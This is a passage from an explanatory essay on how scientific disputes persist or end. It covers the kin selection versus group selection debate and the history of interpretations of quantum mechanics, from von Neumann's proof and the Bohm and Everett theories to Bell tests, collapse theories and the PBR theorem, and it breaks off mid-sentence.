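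Van Veelen also tested the idea on simulated data for a non-social trait. He generated offspring from a curved relationship between trait and fitness, with a true linear effect of zero and a true curved effect of 1. A version of Price's equation with a curved term gave 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the curved one. A straight-line version gave a linear effect of 0.984 even though it held exactly for the same data, which shows that an equation can be exactly true without its terms measuring real effects.

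He concludes that "does Hamilton's rule hold?" is ill-posed and that biologists can stop trying to answer it. He thinks they should find out how fitness depends on each partner's behavior, and then use the rule that matches. In this report's terms, he claims to have dissolved the question.

By his account, defenders of the general rule reply that it holds for any parents and any offspring, and they prefer to use the same equation every time and fold complications such as the bonus into *b* and *c*. Frank, who favors kin selection, makes the broader point that a total effect can always be separated into causes in more than one way, and that the choice reflects the researcher's aim. A biologist comparing many species may well want the same three quantities for each, even if they are only averages.

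Van Veelen's argument is convincing against anyone who prefers Hamilton's rule just because it never fails, but it does not make the general rule useless. His alternative is also harder to use in practice, because detecting a bonus requires more data than estimating an average. Finding the right formula for fitness also does not settle how much selection acts on groups, because in the water strider case researchers could agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about that.

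### Different questions about the same groups

According to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, biologists who argue about the "unit of selection" have been asking four separate questions:

- Which things interact with their surroundings in a way that makes some of them more successful than others?
- Which things pass on what is inherited?
- Which things have adaptations, in the sense of features that look designed for a purpose?
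- Which things benefit from evolution by selection?

Whether some groups succeed more than others and whether groups have adaptations are separate questions, and their answers can differ. In Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles, whole populations succeeded or failed depending on their size, and the beetles' genes passed on the difference. But a large population is not obviously an adaptation of the population. Wade's results therefore do not contradict George Williams's criticism of group selection, which was about adaptation rather than success.

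In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) reviewed 94 studies of group selection models. Of the 68 that discussed equivalence, 12 affirmed it without qualification, only 3 rejected it, and 53 qualified it. Among those 53, 39 treated equivalence as dependent on the case or the assumptions, and 14 accepted that the models are formally equivalent but held that they explain different things. Three-quarters of the 68 studies also discussed more than one kind of equivalence, such as making the same predictions and describing the same causes.

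Very few of these researchers, then, deny the mathematics. But the review searched only titles and keywords, and it included only studies that discussed group selection or multilevel selection, the theory that selection can act on individuals and groups at once. It probably undercounts biologists who think the equivalence settled everything, because they may use kin selection and never mention groups. One person also made all the classifications.

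Martins and Nomura agree with Lloyd that the dispute persists largely because researchers ask different questions. Their figures only modestly support this. Studies aimed mainly at explaining adaptations were more likely to affirm equivalence without qualification (7 of 19) than those aimed mainly at explaining how populations change (3 of 23). But when Martins and Nomura combined all the qualified and negative positions and compared the types of study, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. More than a third of the 94 studies did not fit either type.

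### What counts as evidence for group selection

Other biologists want to stop debating the theory and look at the data. For *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026) screened 2,950 articles and counted 280 that supported multilevel selection, 100 from the field and 180 from experiments. They left out 166 studies that named group selection only as a possible explanation.

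"Support" in this count means only that a study explicitly measured selection at different levels, not that selection on groups was stronger. The review's figures from 21 studies that used contextual analysis show no general pattern. Selection on groups was sometimes stronger than selection on individuals and sometimes weaker, and the two could act in the same or opposite directions. Marín and colleagues also expect that some studies with negative results went unpublished.

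Their definition of multilevel selection is also broad, covering any case in which an individual's reproduction depends on the composition of its group. Kin selection theorists also expect individuals to be affected by their neighbors, so they could accept most of these studies without changing their minds. The studies are better evidence against the older view that selection on groups is too weak to matter.

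Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to prevent it. In 1996 James Craig and William Muir reported on a line of hens bred from the most productive cages instead of the most productive individuals. Mortality in the group-selected line fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. A breeder can use this method without deciding whether it is really kin selection.

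Students learn little of this from their textbooks. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* (Greene, McPeek and colleagues, 2025) examined nine widely used undergraduate textbooks on evolution and animal behavior. All nine mentioned group selection and its controversial history. Of the 33 passages about the controversy, 67 percent gave multilevel selection no support. Some theoretical support appeared in 30 percent, but these passages added that the evidence was thin or that multilevel selection was mathematically equivalent to individual or kin selection. Only 9 percent supported it fully. Some passages fell into more than one category. Of the passages that favored individual selection, 62 percent did not explain why.

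Several members of the team study multilevel selection, and two also worked on the review of 280 studies, so they are not neutral judges of what textbooks should say. But their counts suggest that many textbooks still present the 1960s rejection of group selection as a verdict, decades after specialists began asking a different question.

### One process or two?

Even biologists and philosophers who accept the equivalence disagree about what it means. In *Master Class*, a published conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, David Sloan Wilson compares kin selection and group selection to English and Spanish, because both describe the same causes and someone who speaks only one may think the other is confused. He considers the change since the 1970s a great success. Authors then had to assure readers that they were not invoking group selection, and now they are almost obliged to acknowledge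 equivalence.

Birch is less satisfied, because he sees two camps that accept the equivalence but still regard each other's language as a pointless complication. Andy Gardner, a kin selection theorist, accepts a form of equivalence but argues that kin selection has the richer mathematics, because it can handle populations with different classes of members, such as queens and workers. In the other camp, David Sloan Wilson and Edward Wilson ended a 2007 paper with "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups. Everything else is commentary."

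Birch thinks both theories became general by stretching their main terms. "Relatedness" no longer requires kinship, and "group" can mean two animals that meet only once. He proposes measuring two narrower quantities. *K* is how closely the individuals are related across their whole genomes, and *G* is how stable and clearly bounded their groups are. A process with high *K* and low *G* is kin selection, and one with low *K* and high *G* is group selection. The cells of an animal's body score high on both, and Birch sees no point in arguing which name applies to them.

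This would make kin selection and group selection distinct again, and biologists could investigate how much each matters in a given species. David Sloan Wilson prefers the broad definition of a group because it fits the puzzle of altruism that group selection was meant to solve. He also points out that *K* and *G* leave out important differences. Many plants drop their seeds close by, so their neighbors are relatives, which should favor altruism. But the extra offspring of an altruistic patch compete mainly with one another, which can cancel the advantage. Caterpillars that help their siblings and later fly away as butterflies avoid this competition. Birch agrees that the scale of competition matters and says he never meant *K* and *G* to be the only variables.

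The equivalence did end the dispute over which theory correctly predicts evolutionary change, where its conditions hold. Biologists now argue about causes, the form that fitness takes and what to call a group. Okasha wrote in 2015 that it was unclear whether the two sides disagreed about any facts. But some of the newer questions are factual, including whether two altruists do better together than would be expected from their separate contributions, and how stable and closely related early human groups were.

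## Why physicists stopped arguing about what quantum mechanics means

Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict how atoms, electrons and light behave. They developed it in the mid-1920s and soon agreed on how to calculate with it, but not on what it implies about the world. As with kin selection and group selection, rival accounts gave the same predictions. By the 1950s most physicists had stopped arguing about them, although Quanta Magazine's *'It's a Mess'* (2025) describes the theory's meaning as unsettled after a hundred years.

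### One atom, two outcomes

Some atoms have a property called spin that gives only two results, up or down, when a physicist measures it along a vertical line. Quantum mechanics describes such an atom by a state:

*a*(up) + *b*(down)

The numbers *a* and *b* are called amplitudes, and their squares give the probabilities of the two results. If the amplitudes are complex numbers, physicists square their absolute values. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the atom has a 36 percent chance of giving "up" and a 64 percent chance of giving "down".

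If *a* and *b* are equal, a sideways measurement gives the same result every time. A mixture of atoms, half up and half down, gives each sideways result half the time, so the plus sign does not mean that the atom is already up or already down and nobody knows which.

Between measurements the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which involves no chance. The equation is also linear, meaning that the result for a sum of two states is the sum of the results for each. A reliable detector must read "up" for an up atom and "down" for a down atom. For an atom in the combined state, linearity then gives

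[0.6(up) + 0.8(down)](detector ready) → 0.6(up)(detector reads "up") + 0.8(down)(detector reads "down")

The final state contains both readings, but anyone who looks at the detector sees only one. Physicists call this the measurement problem. Including the observer in the calculation doesn't solve it, because the state then contains both an observer who has seen "up" and one who has seen "down".

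In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann distinguished two ways an atom's state changes. The state follows the Schrödinger equation until someone measures the atom, then jumps at random to one outcome. This gives the right predictions but doesn't specify what counts as a measurement. A detector is also made of atoms, so it is unclear why the Schrödinger equation should stop applying to it. The historian of physics Olival Freire explains von Neumann's distinction, and his *Science and exile* covers the disputes of the 1950s in detail.

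### Three descriptions of the same measurement

The *Copenhagen* view is named after the home city of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr held that physicists must describe a detector in the terms of classical physics, and that the state is a tool for predicting what the detector will read. After a reading of "up", the physicist uses the state (up) for later predictions, and on this view there is nothing further to explain about how the other outcome disappeared. *How can it be like that?* (2023) quotes Bohr's remark that "there is no quantum world". Bohr also introduced *complementarity*, the principle that two descriptions, such as wave and particle, can both be necessary but apply only in different experiments.

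The American physicist David Bohm proposed in 1952 that every particle always has an exact position and that a wave guides its motion. Bohm and two colleagues later extended the theory to spin. To measure vertical spin, a physicist sends an atom through a magnet that splits the wave into an upper and a lower part. The atom's starting position in the beam determines which part it ends up in. Because the possible paths do not cross, the atoms in the top 36 percent of the beam go up and the rest go down. Bohm assumed that atoms start out distributed according to the square of the wave's size, and his equations preserve this distribution. Nobody can control the starting positions more finely than this distribution allows, so physicists can't use them to predict any individual result, just as they can't detect Lorentz's ether.

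In 1957 Hugh Everett, a student at Princeton, proposed that the Schrödinger equation always holds and that both outcomes occur. After the measurement, the detector and the observer have recorded "up" in one branch and "down" in another. The branches do not affect each other, so no observer notices the split.

Getting the right frequencies takes more work in Everett's theory. After 1,000 measurements there is a branch for every possible sequence of results, and in most of these sequences about half the results are "up". Everett did not count branches equally. He gave each one a weight equal to the square of its amplitude. The total weight of the branches with *k* "up" results in *n* measurements is

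[*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × 0.36*ᵏ* × 0.64*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*

For *n* = 1,000, about 95 percent of the weight belongs to branches in which between 33 and 39 percent of the results are "up". An observer who expects to be in a high-weight branch will therefore expect the usual frequencies, though critics question what justifies using the weights this way.

The Copenhagen, Bohm and Everett accounts all predict a 36 percent chance of an outcome with amplitude 0.6, because each uses the squared amplitude. In the Copenhagen view, squaring the amplitude to get a probability is a basic rule. In Bohm's theory, the squared amplitude gives the distribution of particles' starting positions, and in Everett's it gives the weight of each branch. The three accounts made the same predictions for the experiments physicists could do in the 1950s, except that Bohm had no satisfactory version of his theory for particles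 moving near the speed of light.

### Bohr, Einstein and a faulty proof

Albert Einstein disliked the Copenhagen view from the start. In discussions that began at a conference in 1927, he described thought experiments meant to get around Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be known, but Bohr found a flaw in each.

Einstein tried a different argument in 1935, with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. They imagined two particles that interact and then fly apart, so that measuring the position of one reveals the position of the other, and measuring its momentum reveals the other's momentum. If measuring one particle cannot disturb the other when they are far apart, they argued, the distant particle must have had a definite position and a definite momentum all along. Quantum mechanics never assigns exact values to both,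 so they concluded that it was incomplete.

Bohr was "initially stumped and aghast", according to Galileo Unbound's *A Short History of Quantum Entanglement*. He answered that the two measurements require different equipment, so physicists cannot combine the results into one description of the particle. Most physicists thought Bohr had won, but Einstein was never persuaded. In *What's Wrong with This Pillow?*, the physicist David Mermin quotes a letter in which Einstein called the philosophy of Heisenberg and Bohr "a gentle pillow for the true believer".

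Physicists also believed that von Neumann had ruled out theories like Bohm's. His 1932 book included a proof against *hidden variables*, extra facts about a particle that would determine the result of every measurement. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the error in it to one assumption. For any two quantities *R* and *S*, von Neumann required that

average of (*R* + *S*) = average of *R* + average of *S*

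even when nobody can measure *R* and *S* together. This is true of every quantum state. But if hidden variables fix each result, the average for atoms with the same hidden variables is simply that result, so the results themselves would have to add up.

Spin shows why no set of hidden values can meet von Neumann's requirement that the value of a sum equal the sum of the values. Let *X* be the sideways spin and *Z* the vertical spin, each with the value +1 or −1. In quantum mechanics, *X* + *Z* is √2 times the spin along the diagonal, so measuring it gives √2 or −√2. But adding the values of *X* and *Z* gives 2, 0 or −2.

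Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 that the requirement needs to hold only for the whole collection of atoms in a quantum state, not for every smaller group that hidden variables might pick out. For atoms whose sideways spin, *X*, is always +1, quantum mechanics gives an average of 0 for *Z* and 1 for *X* + *Z*. Hidden values could produce these averages if *Z* were +1 for half the atoms and −1 for half, and *X* + *Z* were √2 for about 85 percent and −√2 for the rest. The averages would add up, even though the values of *X* and *Z* for a single atom would sum to 2 or 0, never to √2 or −√2.

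According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists largely ignored Hermann's criticism of von Neumann's proof for nearly thirty years, until John Bell independently made the same point in 1966. The philosopher Dennis Dieks argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that both critics misread von Neumann, who meant to exclude only hidden variables that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. On this reading, the additivity rule defines what *R* + *S* means. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already define *R* + *S*, so the rule is a further claim that can be false. On either reading, the proof did not exclude Bohm's theory.

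### The reception of Bohm and Everett

Leading physicists gave other reasons for rejecting Bohm's theory. Freire finds that von Neumann's proof played no part in the arguments of the theory's main opponents, and Bohm heard that von Neumann considered the theory correct and even "elegant". Wolfgang Pauli accepted that it was logically consistent but called it "artificial metaphysics". He objected that it treated position and momentum differently, although this made no difference to observations, and that Bohm had borrowed the distribution of starting positions from the quantum theory he wanted to explain. Bohm and Jean-Pierre Vigier answered the second objection in 1954 by adding random disturbances that would produce this distribution.

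At a conference in Brazil in 1952, Isidor Rabi asked Bohm for a prediction that his theory made first and ordinary quantum mechanics then had to match. Bohm replied that critics had once made the same complaint about atoms. This was a fair answer for a new theory, but Bohm and his colleagues found no such prediction during the 1950s, and some of his supporters gave up.

Léon Rosenfeld, a close associate of Bohr, tried to keep Bohm's theory out of print. He wrote to the editors of *Nature*, who stopped work on an article by Bohm, and advised publishers against translating a book by Bohm's ally Louis de Broglie. He refused to debate complementarity with Bohm, saying there was nothing controversial about it. He also objected when Heisenberg used the phrase "Copenhagen interpretation", because it implied that there were others, and Heisenberg agreed that the phrase was unfortunate.

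Bohm had also lost his job. Princeton did not renew his appointment in 1951, after he refused to answer a congressional committee's questions about his links with the Communist Party, and he moved to Brazil. Some historians blame this for the poor reception of his theory. Freire disagrees, comparing Bohm with Everett, who worked for the Pentagon but whose theory was received no better. Everett's supervisor, John Wheeler, took a draft of the dissertation to Copenhagen in 1956, where one of Bohr's circle called it theology. Everett's published paper received no more than 20 citations in its first decade, and he never wrote about the subject again. In addition, Bohm's most active opponents worked in Europe, where American anticommunism had little influence on them.

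### Careers, classrooms and journals

Freire calls the physicists who kept working on these questions "quantum dissidents". They supported different interpretations, and he notes in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* that they agreed on little except that the subject deserved research. He writes in *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022) that some of them seriously harmed their careers by pursuing it. When the young French physicist Alain Aspect told Bell that he wanted to do an experiment on the foundations of quantum mechanics, Bell asked whether he had a permanent job.

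John Clauser, a graduate student at Columbia in the 1960s, later recalled famous professors telling him that work on the meaning of quantum mechanics would ruin his career. Murgueitio Ramírez reports in *On how Epistemological Letters changed the foundations of quantum mechanics* that there were 1,053 applicants for 53 physics jobs in 1971, so few students could risk ignoring this advice. Clauser felt mistreated, which may have affected his recollections, and not every senior physicist was hostile. He writes in *Early History of Bell's Theorem Theory and Experiment* that his employer at Berkeley let him spend half his time on an experiment in this area.

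Students also heard less about what quantum mechanics means. After the Second World War, American universities trained far more physicists. The historian David Kaiser compared lecture notes from graduate courses in different departments (*Quantum Legacies*, 2020). Where classes were three times as large, the share of teaching time spent on conceptual puzzles was only a fifth as large. Written exams changed from essays to calculations. One student at the California Institute of Technology complained in 1953 that studying paradoxes had been no use in the exam.

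Military money alone doesn't seem to explain this practical turn, although it paid for 98 percent of American academic physics research in 1954, according to Kaiser's lecture *Cold War Classroom* (2020). Lothar Nordheim had directed physics at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory and was about to work full-time on the hydrogen bomb when he taught quantum mechanics at Duke in 1950. Yet with only a dozen students, he devoted whole lectures to its conceptual difficulties.

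Textbooks followed the same pattern. Bohm's 1951 textbook, which he wrote before developing his own theory, reached the Schrödinger equation on page 191. Leonard Schiff's rival book reached it on page 21 and became the standard text, largely because its exercises suited big classes. Kaiser counted 6,261 problems in 33 American graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1979, and only about 10 percent required any discussion in words.

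When enrollments collapsed, some of these questions came back. Stanford admitted 37 new graduate students in physics in 1969 and 16 in 1972. That year, 40 percent of the problems on its main exam included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the share of the previous decade. The reversal strengthens Kaiser's case that class size mattered, although interest in the foundations was also reviving by then for other reasons.

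Class size explains less about Europe, or about which interpretation students accepted. Freire cites a count by the historian Helge Kragh, who found that 40 of 43 textbooks published between 1928 and 1937 discussed the uncertainty principle, but only eight mentioned Bohr's idea of complementarity. Evidently, many physicists believed that Bohr had solved the problem even though they hadn't studied his solution.

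Journals made it harder to publish on the subject. Clauser remembered that the *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, had a policy of rejecting papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics unless they were mathematical and made new, testable quantitative predictions. *Quantum entanglement* (2015) goes further and describes debates on the subject as "formally forbidden". The criteria the journal's editor announced in 1973 were less absolute. As quoted in a letter in *Physics Today* the next year, they called for papers that explained new observations, revealed new relations between known data, or used fewer and simpler assumptions than existing theories. The letter's writer doubted that many ordinary papers met such standards. An interpretation that made the same predictions as its rivals would have had particular trouble meeting them.

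Most physicists lost interest in the question, many because they thought the field had already reached a verdict. They based this belief partly on a proof that did not show what they thought it did.

### "Shut up and calculate"

People often sum up the postwar attitude as "shut up and calculate." The earliest known use of the phrase is in the physicist David Mermin's April 1989 column in *Physics Today*, though people often attribute it to Richard Feynman. Mermin offered it as a one-sentence summary of what the Copenhagen interpretation meant to him, and added that he would not shut up.

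By 2004 David Mermin had forgotten writing the phrase "shut up and calculate", and he was alarmed to read that it was "Feynman's famous dictum". In *Could Feynman Have Said This?* (2004), he describes finding about a dozen websites that credited Feynman, none of which gave a source. He concluded that he had probably coined the phrase himself, inspired by Harvard professors who had told him to stop worrying about what quantum mechanics meant and produce some results. By then he thought it described Bohr's view unfairly.

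The serious position behind the slogan is *instrumentalism*, which holds that a theory's purpose is to predict what people will observe. Quantum mechanics does this with extraordinary precision. If three accounts of a measurement all give an outcome a 36 percent chance, choosing between them will not improve the prediction, and it takes time from problems that physicists can solve. Feynman told his students that questions of interpretation were "not necessary for the further development of physics". The postwar decades give him some support. Kaiser points out that later editions of Schiff's textbook gave beginning graduate students problems that would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier.

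This is a good reason for most physicists to work on other things, but interpretation has still been useful to physics. Thinking about Bohm's theory led Bell to the theorem that later revived the subject. The question of what the state is also remains. To say that it is only a tool for calculation is to give one answer, which both Bohm and Everett would reject. Instrumentalists, who give this answer, also assume that the detector gives one definite reading, which does not follow from the Schrödinger equation alone.

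Mermin made a similar point about a neutron surrounded by counters. Its state changes smoothly and predictably, but a counter goes "ping" at an unpredictable moment. If the state describes only what physicists know, they can't infer from its smoothness whether the world changes smoothly. If it describes the neutron itself, they still have to explain the ping. Mermin was willing to believe that some questions about quantum mechanics are foolish, but he thought nobody could fairly dismiss a question without first saying what it was.

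Bohm's and Everett's theories make the same predictions, but they cannot both be true, so the question of what quantum mechanics means remains. If a detector reads "up", Everett's theory implies that another observer has seen "down", and Bohm's implies that nobody has. Kin selection and group selection, by contrast, can both be correct descriptions of the same births.

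## How the argument about quantum mechanics came back

The main accounts of quantum mechanics made the same predictions, so physicists had good reason to think that experiments could not help them choose. In 1964 John Bell, who worked at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, showed that experiments could at least rule out a large class of accounts. Bell had noticed that in Bohm's theory a measurement on one particle can instantly affect another one far away. He proved that no theory of hidden variables could avoid this if it matched every prediction of quantum mechanics.

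### A limit of two

Most experimenters use a version of Bell's theorem called the CHSH inequality, after the surnames of John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969.

A source sends the two photons of a pair to two distant laboratories. Each laboratory sets a polarizing filter to one of two angles, and records +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that hidden variables fix in advance what each photon would do at either angle. Let *A* and *A*′ be the results for the two angles in one laboratory, and *B* and *B*′ those in the other. For every pair of photons,

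*AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′)

Since *B* and *B*′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 for each pair, and its average over many pairs, *S*, must lie between −2 and 2. The limit also holds if the hidden variables fix only the chance of each result.

Nobody can measure *A* and *A*′ on the same photon, so experimenters measure the four products on different pairs and combine the averages. This requires two assumptions. One is *locality*, which here means that the result in one laboratory does not depend on the angle chosen in the other. The other is that the choice of angles is independent of the hidden variables, so that the pairs measured at each setting are a fair sample.

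Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value for some *entangled* photons, which share a single quantum state. If the two filters differ by an angle θ, the average product of the results is cos 2θ. Put the filters at 0° and 45° in one laboratory and at 22.5° and −22.5° in the other. Three of the four combinations then differ by 22.5° and the last by 67.5°, which gives

*S* = 3 cos 45° − cos 135° = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

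### Testing the limit

Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first test at Berkeley in 1972, using pairs of photons from calcium atoms, and the results agreed with quantum mechanics. In 1982 Alain Aspect and his colleagues near Paris measured *S* directly and found 2.697, with an uncertainty of 0.015. Quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 for their imperfect equipment. In another experiment that year, they changed the filter settings while the photons were in flight.

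A determined critic could still defend local hidden variables. The detectors missed most of the photons, and the hidden variables might have influenced which ones registered. Aspect's settings also changed in a regular pattern, so earlier settings could in principle have influenced how the photons behaved at later ones. Physicists called these gaps loopholes and did not close the main ones in a single experiment until 2015.

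In 2015, a team in Delft tested Bell's inequality with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometers apart. They obtained a result from every trial and completed each measurement within the 4.3 microseconds light takes to travel between the diamonds. In 245 trials they found *S* = 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, reported photon experiments the same year with far more data. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger, who had led much of the work on entangled photons in Vienna, shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.

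### What the Bell tests ruled out

Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, explains that quantum physics cannot be both realist and local, where "realist" means that particles have properties whether or not anyone measures them. This result is a verdict against the kind of theory Einstein hoped for in 1935.

Bohm's theory survives the Bell tests because it is not local. Everett's survives because Bell assumed that each measurement has one result, and in Everett's theory every possible result occurs. The tests also don't contradict Bohr's followers, who had never believed that the photons carried predetermined results. A few physicists keep local hidden variables by giving up the assumption that the experimenters' choice of angles is independent of the photons' properties. Their superdeterministic theories hold that whatever determined those properties long ago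 also influenced the experimenters' choices. No Bell test can exclude this, but a tobacco company could use the same argument to dismiss a randomized trial, by claiming that the coin tosses used to assign patients were matched to the patients' health.

### Decoherence

In 1970 the German physicist H. Dieter Zeh began to study the air and light around the detector, which earlier discussions of measurement had mostly ignored. Wojciech Zurek and others developed the idea in the 1980s, and physicists now call the process *decoherence*.

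An isolated atom with equal amplitudes for spin up and spin down always gives the same sideways result. Now let photons scatter off it in a way that depends slightly on whether it is up or down. Let *s* measure how similar the two resulting states of the surroundings are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are completely distinguishable. In the simplest case, the chance of the original sideways result becomes

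½(1 + *s*)

If each photon leaves a similarity of 0.99, then after 1,000 photons *s* is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The sideways results are then almost exactly half and half, as they would be for an ordinary mixture of up atoms and down atoms. Far more than 1,000 photons and air molecules hit a coin-sized detector every second, so nobody will see its two readings interfere.

Decoherence explains why large objects seem to follow classical physics, and why the boundary between the quantum and classical worlds is gradual. It does not explain why an observer sees only one reading. After decoherence the state still contains both "up" and "down", with the same amplitudes as before, although the surroundings have made it practically impossible to detect the combination. Everettians conclude that both readings occur, while Bohmians conclude that the particles are in only one of the two parts. Decoherence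 helps both groups because it explains why the other part has no visible effect.

### A use for the foundations

The subject also became useful. In 1991 Artur Ekert showed that two people could use Bell's theorem to share a secret code. If an eavesdropper already knew what every photon would do, the results would be predetermined and *S* could not exceed 2. A measured value close to 2√2 therefore shows that the eavesdropper knows almost nothing. Later versions do not require users to trust the company that built their equipment. *Quantum state discrimination and its applications* (2017) describes another link between quantum foundations and information processing: the problem of working out which of several possible states a particle was prepared in.

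Quantum computers also gave engineers a practical reason to care, because these machines depend on keeping many particles entangled, and decoherence ruins the calculation. *Nonlocality as a Benchmarking Tool for Quantum Processors* (2026) uses Bell-type tests to judge how good a chip is. *Closing objectivity loophole in Bell tests on a public quantum computer* (2025) reports 30 million trials per setting on four IBM machines. Some groups of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, exceeded Bell's limit but also showed signs that one side's setting had affected the other side's results. Such an effect is a fault in the chip and would spoil a serious test of locality.

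Some physicists think quantum computers also support the interpretation that there are parallel universes. When Google announced its Willow chip in 2024, Hartmut Neven, who founded its quantum computing group, argued that the chip's speed lent support to this idea. The speed is weak evidence, because the other interpretations predict that the chip will be just as fast.

### Theories that change the equation

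*Collapse theories* differ from the other accounts because they change the Schrödinger equation, and so they make different predictions. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that the wave of every particle occasionally shrinks to a small region by itself. For a single particle this happens about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years, so it hardly ever disturbs an experiment on atoms. A detector with 10²³ particles is another matter:

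10²³/10¹⁶ = 10⁷ collapses per second

The positions of the particles in a detector's pointer are linked, so one collapse gives the whole pointer a definite reading. The theory therefore solves the measurement problem with laws that don't refer to measurement.

An obvious test is to look for interference in larger and larger objects. A group in Vienna has found it in clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. But such a cluster contains only about 170,000 protons and neutrons, so under the original theory it would collapse about once in 1,900 years, far too rarely for such a short experiment to detect.

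Physicists get much stricter limits by looking for a side effect. Random collapses should jostle charged particles and make them give off faint X-rays. Detectors built deep underground in Italy to search for dark matter are well suited to looking for these X-rays. In 2025 the team running one of them, XENONnT, reported no such signal. For the standard continuous version of the theory, their limits were about a hundred times tighter than previous ones. They excluded the strength and range that the theory's inventors had first suggested. An earlier underground search had ruled out the simplest version of a related proposal, by Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, that gravity causes collapse.

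Theorists can respond by changing the numbers in their models, or by assuming a kind of random disturbance that produces fewer X-rays. They can't do this forever, because collapses that are too rare or too weak would no longer give detectors definite readings. So this part of the dispute could end in an ordinary verdict.

### Can the quantum state be mere information?

In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *A Strange Quantum Theorem Has Killed Einstein's Reality* presented recent work as the end of the view that things have properties of their own, the way a red billiard ball is red even in the dark. Three days later, *Эйнштейн всё же ошибался?* (Antipov, 2026) covered the same subject and explained the PBR theorem. The theorem, named after Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph, rules out less than the Quanta headline suggests.

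Two weather forecasters with different information may put the chance of rain at 70 percent and 40 percent for the same town at the same moment. Both forecasts fit the same weather, because a forecast describes what someone knows. Einstein suggested in a letter to Erwin Schrödinger that quantum states might be like this, with several states equally justified for one real situation. Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph (2011), in *On the reality of the quantum state*, proved that this cannot be right if two assumptions hold:

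- An isolated system has a real physical condition, which determines the chances of measurement results.
- Systems prepared independently have independent physical conditions.

In the proof, a physicist prepares each atom either as "up" or as "right", a sideways state equal to (up + down)/√2. The opposite sideways state, "left", is (up − down)/√2. If the quantum state is only information, some physical conditions of the atom can result from either preparation. The physicist then prepares two atoms separately, each as up or right, and measures them jointly, with the four possible outcomes below. Quantum mechanics forbids each outcome for one of the four possible preparations of the pair.

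| Outcome (each divided by √2) | Never occurs if the atoms were prepared as |
|---|---|
| (up)(down) + (down)(up) | up, up |
| (up)(left) + (down)(right) | up, right |
| (right)(down) + (left)(up) | right, up |
| (right)(left) + (left)(right) | right, right |

Sometimes both atoms will be in a condition that fits either preparation. The measuring device's outcome then cannot depend on which of the four preparations the physicist used. Every possible outcome is forbidden for one of the four, so forbidden outcomes must sometimes occur, which contradicts quantum mechanics.

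The theorem excludes the view that the quantum state is incomplete information about a hidden physical reality. It does not affect Bohm's and Everett's theories, in which the state is part of reality. Bohm's particles even have positions when nobody is looking, so the theorem leaves room for that part of Einstein's view. At the other extreme, *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) points out that the theorem does not refute the view that there is no underlying condition for the state to describe. One version of this view is QBism, in which a quantum state expresses one person's expectations about what they will experience.

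Someone who wants to keep that position can reject the assumption about independence. *On the Status of Quantum State Realism* (2019) questions this assumption because it treats the condition of a whole system as a list of the conditions of its parts, which is true in classical physics but not in every realist theory. Pusey and colleagues regard the models that drop the assumption as "extremely contrived", much like those that escape Bell's theorem by denying free choice of measurement settings.

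In *From Joint to Single-System ψ-Onticity Without Preparation Independence*, Gao (2026) argues that the assumption is unnecessary. He reasons that once the theorem shows that the quantum state of two separately prepared atoms is real, the mathematics of combined systems makes each atom's state real too. But without the assumption, the theorem doesn't show that the joint state is real. The joint measurement shows only that no physical condition of the two atoms fits all four preparations at once, and some conditions might still fit two or three of them.

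Yang, Yuan and Barnes (2025), in *Experimental Demonstration of the PBR Test on a Superconducting Processor*, looked for the forbidden outcomes on an IBM quantum computer. They tested the strongest version of the information view, in which the preparations share as many physical conditions as quantum mechanics could possibly allow. For up and right that is a fraction 1 − 1/√2, or 0.29, of the cases. Both atoms are then in a shared condition 0.29² of the time, and dividing by the four outcomes gives a forbidden rate of

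0.29²/4 ≈ 2.1 percent

About 97.5 percent of the tests on neighboring qubits fell below the limit, after an allowance for noise. One pair gave a forbidden outcome only 0.36 percent of the time. Qubits farther apart on the chip failed more often because noise builds up in longer circuits. According to the paper's abstract, the results rule out the "epistemic" interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that the quantum state represents knowledge. That claim is too strong, because under the theorem's formula a rate of 0.36 percent still allows an overlap of up to 2 × √0.0036, or 12 percent, and because no such experiment tests the view that there is no underlying reality.

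### A disputed test of Bohm's theory

In 2025 Jan Klaers and colleagues at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, reported in *Nature* an experiment that they said challenged Bohm's theory. They sent photons along a narrow channel toward a barrier that the photons could enter, although classical physics rules this out. Photons also leaked into a second channel alongside at a known rate, so the leak served as a clock. If a quarter of the photons had changed channels after a certain distance, for example, the researchers could work out how long the trip took, and therefore the photons' speed.

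Bohm's theory gives the speed of a particle as

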